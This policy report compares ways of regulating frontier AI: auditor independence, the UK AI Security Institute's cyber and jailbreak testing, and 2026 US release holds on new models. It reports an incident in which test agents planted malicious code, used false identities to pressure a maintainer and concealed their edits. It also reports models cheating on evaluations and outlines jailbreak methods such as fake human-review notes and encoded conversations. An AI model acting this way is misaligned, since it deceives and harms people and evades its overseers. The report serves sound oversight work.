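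Even without friends at a company, an evaluator who needs its models to analyse its records cannot be fully independent of it. METR and Redwood's investigators relied on free use of OpenAI's models to study the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website, adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

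The critics also object to Anthropic's plan to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo said that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets redacted.

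Some redaction is necessary, because a full account of how an evaluator got past the safeguards against nerve agents would help others do the same. Who can check the redactions matters more. A public body with secure storage could keep a complete copy and confirm that the company had removed only what it was allowed to. Illinois came close to this by sending audit reports to state officials, but it lets the company redact them first.

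### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Economists ran a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether auditors favour the firms that pay them. Certain polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves, as large AI developers will in Illinois.

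Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The other plants kept the old system. For the selected plants, the experiment made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
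- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (small particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

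This is unusually good evidence because the plants were selected at random, so the new system very probably caused the change. The experiment also measured the effect on both auditors' reports and the harm itself. But the plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the new pay.

Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the result, but Gujarat's experience suggests that this is not enough when the client still chooses the auditor. Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat experiment. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so legislators could let it collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. It could also hire a second team to repeat a sample of each auditor's checks. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations have the right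 skills and some of them already work for the developers.

A bigger difference is that the auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself and compared it with a government limit. Their work was closer to a technical evaluation than a conformity audit. The regulator could also order a heavily polluting plant to close, so an honest report could be costly for the plant's owner. An honest auditor in Illinois will compare a company's conduct with its own promises. The experiment gives good reason to think that better incentives would make auditors' reports there more accurate, but it is not evidence that checking the promises makes a model less dangerous.

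### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City required algorithm audits several years before Illinois. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using software that scores below it.

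For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in decisions for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That might mean the software was fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

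In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller audited the New York City department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Hiring bias is not a catastrophic risk, and the audits were simple calculations compared with a test of a frontier model. The problem of coverage still applies, since only a developer knows for certain how much computing power it used in training. Illinois has reduced this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement with the state from January 2027. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, and there are so few companies of this size that reporters and rival developers should notice if one is missing. They will find it harder to judge whether an auditor was thorough.

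### How much confidence an audit should give

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company finances, but nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI. One auditor could therefore spend a week examining a developer and another could spend six months examining the same developer, and both could conclude that it had substantially complied.

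*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference visible. The first level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, much like the outside tests that some developers already commission. At higher levels, auditors spend longer, see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. The highest level involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and it is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels need methods that researchers haven't yet developed.

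The levels could help readers of an audit report, because a clean result from a week's work should count for less than one from a permanent team. They could also help legislatures write more precise laws. They do not determine how dangerous a model is allowed to be, so a company could receive a high level of assurance that it had followed a framework with weak limits. Brundage leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, so he has an interest in its growth, though his proposal describes the limits of current practice more candidly than the laws do.

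A shortage of qualified people may keep most audits near the bottom of the scale. Guha and colleagues wrote around 2023 that no US government agency was well placed to audit AI, and that the independence and accuracy of outside auditors are notoriously difficult to ensure. Chiodo believes that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot otherwise examine that role's work. By that standard, a full audit of a frontier developer would need dozens of specialists whom the developers also want to hire. Even a full team would face models that may behave differently when they detect testing.

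Auditors could divide the work by expertise. Accountants and lawyers can check whether a company ran its promised tests, who approved the results and whether staff answered the alerts, so that the few technical specialists can concentrate on attacking the safeguards. California's laws allow for this division, since AB 1405 provides specifically for licensed accountants and SB 813 is for technical experts. But Illinois requires developers to commission only the compliance checks, and until a law also requires technical testing, companies can choose whether anyone outside tests their models.

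## The UK AI Security Institute: public testing and research without power to compel

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and attacks their safeguards, whereas an auditor can meet Illinois's requirements without ever using a developer's model. However, no law obliges developers to give AISI access to their models, and it cannot stop a release or order a company to fix a model.

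The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. It also argued that only governments could run some tests related to national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 it was much larger than the European Commission's enforcement unit, which has the legal powers that AISI lacks. AISI's interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

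### Access by agreement

AISI gets unreleased models through agreements with their developers. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Each developer decides which version AISI receives, how early, and how much AISI learns about the safeguards. AISI can report its findings to the developer and to ministers, and can publish them.

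Voluntary access can be fast. AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before Anthropic agreed to give the European Commission access. But a company could withdraw its cooperation when a bad result would harm it most, and a testing body that wants access to the next model has some reason to avoid criticizing the current one harshly.

AISI can test *open-weight* models without permission because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It has tested several after release, when nobody can recall them.

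### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic, for example, gave AISI Mythos Preview before deployment, and AISI ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network AISI had built for testing. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

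The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. It can use Kali Linux, a standard collection of tools for security testers. AISI lets it process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt. When the record of an attempt becomes too long for the model to handle, software condenses the earlier part.

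AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and grouped them into nine milestones. A model gets credit for each step it completes, so the score can show progress before any model reaches the database.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

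AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. It also ran a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
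| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare the two versions of Mythos Preview precisely. If they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A rule that relies on one test before release could miss such an improvement, because a developer can make a model more dangerous without renaming it.

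### What the score says about a defended network

The simulated network is an easier target than a well-run company's. It has no staff watching for intruders and lacks some common defensive software, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also gives the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

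A low score is also hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI found that performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, which means an attacker with more money might get further. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the records of an attempt before trusting its score.

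AISI's shorter cyber tasks are becoming too easy to measure what the best models can do. Six of them would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. A legal threshold based on these tests would need frequent revision. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

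The results were most immediately useful to defenders. AISI used them to urge organisations to install security updates and restrict access to their systems, in line with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. These measures may reduce the damage from an attack, but that depends on thousands of organisations adopting them.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

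In late July, AISI lost control of one of its own tests. It was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and, as is common in such tests, had switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. All of them came from two models.

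| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

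Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. This was an accident during a routine evaluation, not an experiment designed to measure misconduct. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and reused. The agents had open internet access and ran without classifiers, a combination that is not normal for customers' models. A developer's own staff may use models under conditions closer to these, and AISI drew attention to that risk.

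Some of the agents had misconfigured instructions that led them to believe no permitted solution existed. OpenAI had also given some of its agents impossible tasks earlier that month, before they attacked Hugging Face. The error cannot fully explain AISI's case, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI planned an independent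 review by METR, and Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 records.

AISI deserves credit for being open about its mistakes, but it decided for itself how carefully to contain the test and what to publish afterwards. Any containment rules would therefore need to cover public laboratories as well as companies. The incident also led AISI to measure how often models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

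### How long it takes to defeat a safeguard

AISI's safeguard tests come closer to measuring a reduction in danger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

The experts look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a range of harmful requests. Someone making a weapon would need accurate answers to many questions in a row, so a method that works only once would not be enough. AISI measures how much time and effort an expert needs to find an attack that makes the model comply at a high rate.

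The time needed to jailbreak some models has risen sharply. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team jailbroke the first in about ten minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second, roughly the 40-fold difference that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave for biological misuse in December 2025.

| What Davies compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
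|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row shows how narrow the progress is. Companies put most of their effort into stopping a small set of biological requests, and the same model's safeguards may fail quickly on other subjects. The 40-fold figure also compares only two models. Testers broke the first with an attack that was already public, which gave them a head start they lacked with the second.

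Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better, far too little to explain a 40-fold change. This supports regulation that makes companies put more work into safeguards, since waiting for more capable models would probably not produce the same result.

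AISI had nevertheless defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, and attackers improve too. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat by hand may take an amateur much less time.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards can achieve, because anyone who has the weights can remove the protections. AISI found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tasks. The open models also cost less to run. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A stronger safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay misuse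 by only a few months, unless defenders use that time to prepare.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported changes they made because of government testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes AISI's work on two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week until the products came out in July and August.

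AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some showed that harmful material could enter or leave the product without the moderation system detecting it, and OpenAI changed the product's settings to prevent this. OpenAI also retrained some classifiers and used AISI's universal jailbreaks to test whether its monitoring had improved.

OpenAI reported that AISI thought the complete system had become substantially stronger. AISI's experts could still find universal attacks near the end, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI, so the hours its experts needed do not include the delay that bans would cause.

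Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers. British and American government testers got harmful requests past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material. Anthropic fixed that flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful conversation by encoding it. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would leave similar ones open, so it restructured its safeguards. Anthropic does not separate the British testers' findings from the Americans'.

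These cases are the most direct evidence so far that testing can make a frontier model less dangerous. Outside testers found specific ways to obtain dangerous help, and the developers changed the safeguards in response. In OpenAI's case, the same testers then attacked the improved safeguards and found them harder to defeat. No filed framework or audit in California, Illinois or the EU has yet produced comparable evidence.

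The evidence is still weaker than that from the polluting plants in Gujarat, because there is no comparison with what would have happened without AISI. OpenAI says other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, so someone else might have found the same weaknesses. It also acknowledges that AISI used inside information that real attackers would not have, such as the monitoring models' written reasoning. Some of the flaws would therefore have been much harder for attackers to discover, and fixing them may have reduced the danger less than one would expect from the number of reports.

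Both companies chose what to disclose. They published their accounts on the same day, and neither account included figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the fixes. A better study would have new testers attack the old and new safeguards in random order, without knowing which was which, and with the same time and access for each. Repeating this with companies that had not worked with AISI would help show whether AISI's involvement made the difference. The study would still measure only how hard a model is to misuse, not how many people would try or whether they could build a weapon with the answers.

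AISI also cannot require a company to fix a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to act on its reports, since a public failure involving a biological weapon would be disastrous for them. Those reasons might be weaker if a fix made the product noticeably worse or delayed an important release, and a legal power would matter most in those cases.

### The Alignment Project and other public grants

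AISI also funds outside research. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, supports work on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. An international group of governments, philanthropists and research organisations funds the programme. AISI announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million. According to AISI, grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power and advice from its alignment team.

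Canada pays for four of the projects. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each will receive up to $165,000 a year through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Two are by Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, fellows of the Canadian AI institute Amii, who aim to make advanced systems more trustworthy and secure, according to Amii (2026). An earlier AISI programme offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society as the use of AI spreads. It made 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million in total.

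It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its results. AISI had announced no results from the funded projects by late October 2026, and eight months is a short time for research on an unsolved problem. There is also no documented case yet of a developer changing its practice because of one of these grants. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic came from AISI's own testers, who worked with the companies' engineers and had access to their systems. A university researcher with a grant usually has neither advantage, so even a good result may take longer to reach a product.

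AISI's in-house research has produced more that developers could use. In October 2026 it published a test of removing dangerous material from training data to protect open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering reduced the models' dangerous abilities without doing much damage to their other abilities, but further training might restore the dangerous ones. That is useful to know before a government requires the method or a company relies on it. In July, AISI reported on its attempts to get past the monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI systems. Such work could reduce the risk from companies' internal use of those systems.

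### Should companies have to spend a fixed share on safety?

A government could get far more safety research by making companies pay for it. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A law could turn that appeal into a requirement. A company that spent £3 billion a year on AI research would then have to spend at least £1 billion of it on this work, about 37 times the Alignment Project's total funding.

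Such a law would have to define safety research, but much of what developers do serves both safety and product development. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to exceed its authority and also makes it a better product. A test of hacking ability can warn of danger, but engineers can also use it to make the next model better at hacking. If companies could count all such work, some might reach a third by relabelling what they already do. A narrow definition would make this harder but could exclude useful research that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

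Computing power makes the accounting worse because training runs are so expensive. A company could satisfy the rule by classifying one large run as alignment work, without hiring any safety researchers. It could also move other research to an affiliate that the law does not cover, which would raise the safety share without adding any safety work. A company that found a cheap solution to a serious problem would still have to spend the rest of the required money.

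Inspectors would be checking accounts, so this would be a compliance-based rule that pays for safety research. They could confirm that a company spent £1 billion, but not that it spent the money on the most important dangers or learned anything. A levy would avoid part of this problem, because companies would pay into a public fund and independent scientists would choose the projects. Companies would have less control over what was studied, but the law would also have to give the scientists access to the models.

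The case for requiring more spending rests partly on AISI's own findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's conclusion that differences between safeguards are "usually driven by" how much effort and resource companies have put into them. But the effort that helped was aimed at a particular weakness, and requiring companies to spend a set share of their budget cannot ensure that they target it this way. Where testers can measure a safeguard well, a regulator could instead require it to withstand attacks by a skilled team for a set number of hours, and let the company decide how much to spend. Nobody yet has a test for loss of control that is good enough to support such a standard, so the argument for paying for more research is stronger there.

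## The US federal testing programme of 2026: a release decision without published criteria

The UK's AI Security Institute can warn that a model is dangerous, but it cannot keep the model off the market. In June 2026 the US government kept two new models from the general public. It used a legal order to hold back Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days and a request to OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for 13. The government had just announced a voluntary testing programme but had not yet settled how it would work.

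### A voluntary programme with a classified threshold

President Trump's administration had opposed most AI regulation until April, when Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find weaknesses in software. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, saying that officials might require such models to go through a process so that they reach the public "after they've been proven safe". Officials then argued for weeks over how strict the programme should be and whether to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump postponed one signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

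The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

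The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a pathogen. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This gave developers little protection, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court and officials could still use powers under other laws, as they did ten days later.

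### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend networks. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

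On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

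Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

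If those results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its own analysis. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and officials may have feared that a method which exposed minor flaws could soon expose serious ones.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned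 the next day.

### GPT-5.6 for about twenty companies

By then, the administration had also intervened in the release of GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of partners. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

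OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. The public got access on 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

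| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None cited |
| What testers examined | Amazon's bypass, then the old and new safeguards | The model's capabilities, in tests that neither side has described in detail |
| What came before general release | A new classifier and promises of closer cooperation | Unspecified changes and a "green light" |

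Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Fable 5's suspension, so fear of a similar order cannot be the only reason it cooperated. But after 12 June it also knew that it might receive such an order if it refused.

### The framework of August

The administration finished its framework by the deadline at the start of August and presented it to the leading AI companies at the White House, but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". CBS News' *White House framework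 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September.

Companies that submitted a model would reportedly have to keep it in a high-security environment, log all access to it, and limit their own employees' use during the review. This would address the risk from internal use, which most of the US and European laws barely cover, but only for up to 30 days and only for models that companies chose to submit. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, although AISI found the best of them only months behind the leading closed models on its cyber tasks.

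There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for the government, pointed out in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that developers who know a test's questions can train a model on them. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from a detailed cyber test which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable.

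These reasons apply to the test questions and some of the results, but much less to the list of dangers officials consider, who makes the final decision, and what a developer can do after a bad result. AISI publishes how many steps of a simulated attack each model completes without releasing everything an attacker would need to reproduce the attack. The US government could do something similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

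### Dean Ball's licensing argument

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thinks the programme was never really voluntary. In *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that the order created a licensing system in practice and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Ball is affiliated with OpenAI, whose model was restricted when he wrote, though he states that the essay does not represent the company's views.

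Ball's argument starts from the two models. In both cases a company had a finished product, officials objected, and the public got access only once officials were satisfied. This process works like licensing, whatever the order calls it. But ordinary licensing authorities, such as drug regulators, publish what applicants must show. Ball expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard, because no official would want to approve a powerful model without one.

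That prediction was wrong. Officials let both models go ahead more than three weeks before announcing that the framework was finished. This strengthens his point about unknown requirements, because the government approved the models without telling the public what standard it had used, if any.

Ball also believes that delays are expensive, because developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a two-week delay uses up more than a tenth of it. He adds that developers need experience with real customers to improve their safeguards, and that restricting the best models to a few approved organisations would concentrate power. He still calls the administration's security concerns legitimate.

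The administration says it was responding to an unusual level of capability. The source who spoke to Axios said that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 was similar to Mythos and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate, and denied that the government was intervening more in general. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports a further reason, that intelligence agencies could look for threats before criminals and hostile governments got access. These reasons explain why officials wanted time, but not how they decided that they had had enough. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is also hard to reconcile with a programme that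 required no permission.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government already had a group of specialists in testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

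The June order does not mention CAISI. It has the NSA's director decide which models to cover and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but Ball cites reports that its staff spent much of the spring under a stop-work order and could not talk to other agencies.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government pushed out Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre, and the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials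 said its staff now report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to political pressure on its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still does technical work. In October, Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and found that models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, which the centre helped write, for handling agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, which could have helped in July.

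### What the two models had to show

A law that only requires disclosure could not have kept Fable 5 off the market. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic could have published its test results and continued selling the model. The federal intervention made release depend on test results, which is the main advantage of safety-research-based regulation with a release gate.

The same evidence can justify opposite decisions under different rules. If a developer must withdraw a model whenever anyone finds a way around its safeguards, Fable 5 fails. So would every other frontier model, if Anthropic is right that nobody can yet build safeguards that stop all jailbreaks. If the developer must withdraw the model only when a bypass gives attackers abilities they could not get from other models, then on Anthropic's evidence Fable 5 passes without any changes. The public does not know whether officials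 applied either rule.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists praised the safeguards on both the model it had blocked and the one it approved. CAISI has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards improved.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily someone could turn it into a real attack or find it in the first place. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can produce the same results. A public scale would let a developer predict how officials would react to a finding, and let others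 check whether officials treated two companies alike. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so officials would need to set the score that stops a release.

### Whether the delays reduced any danger

The new classifier is the only specific improvement either company has described. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and measures how well the classifier blocks one technique the company already knew about, so it reveals little about other techniques. If the technique only gave access to things weaker models could do, then blocking it barely reduced the chance of an attack. No public measurement exists for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI has not said what it changed.

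The delays may also have helped by giving organisations with early access time to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, using the models, before attackers got the models. But no agency has published how many weaknesses defenders fixed because of the extra time. OpenAI argued that restricted access also keeps useful tools from defenders who were not chosen as partners.

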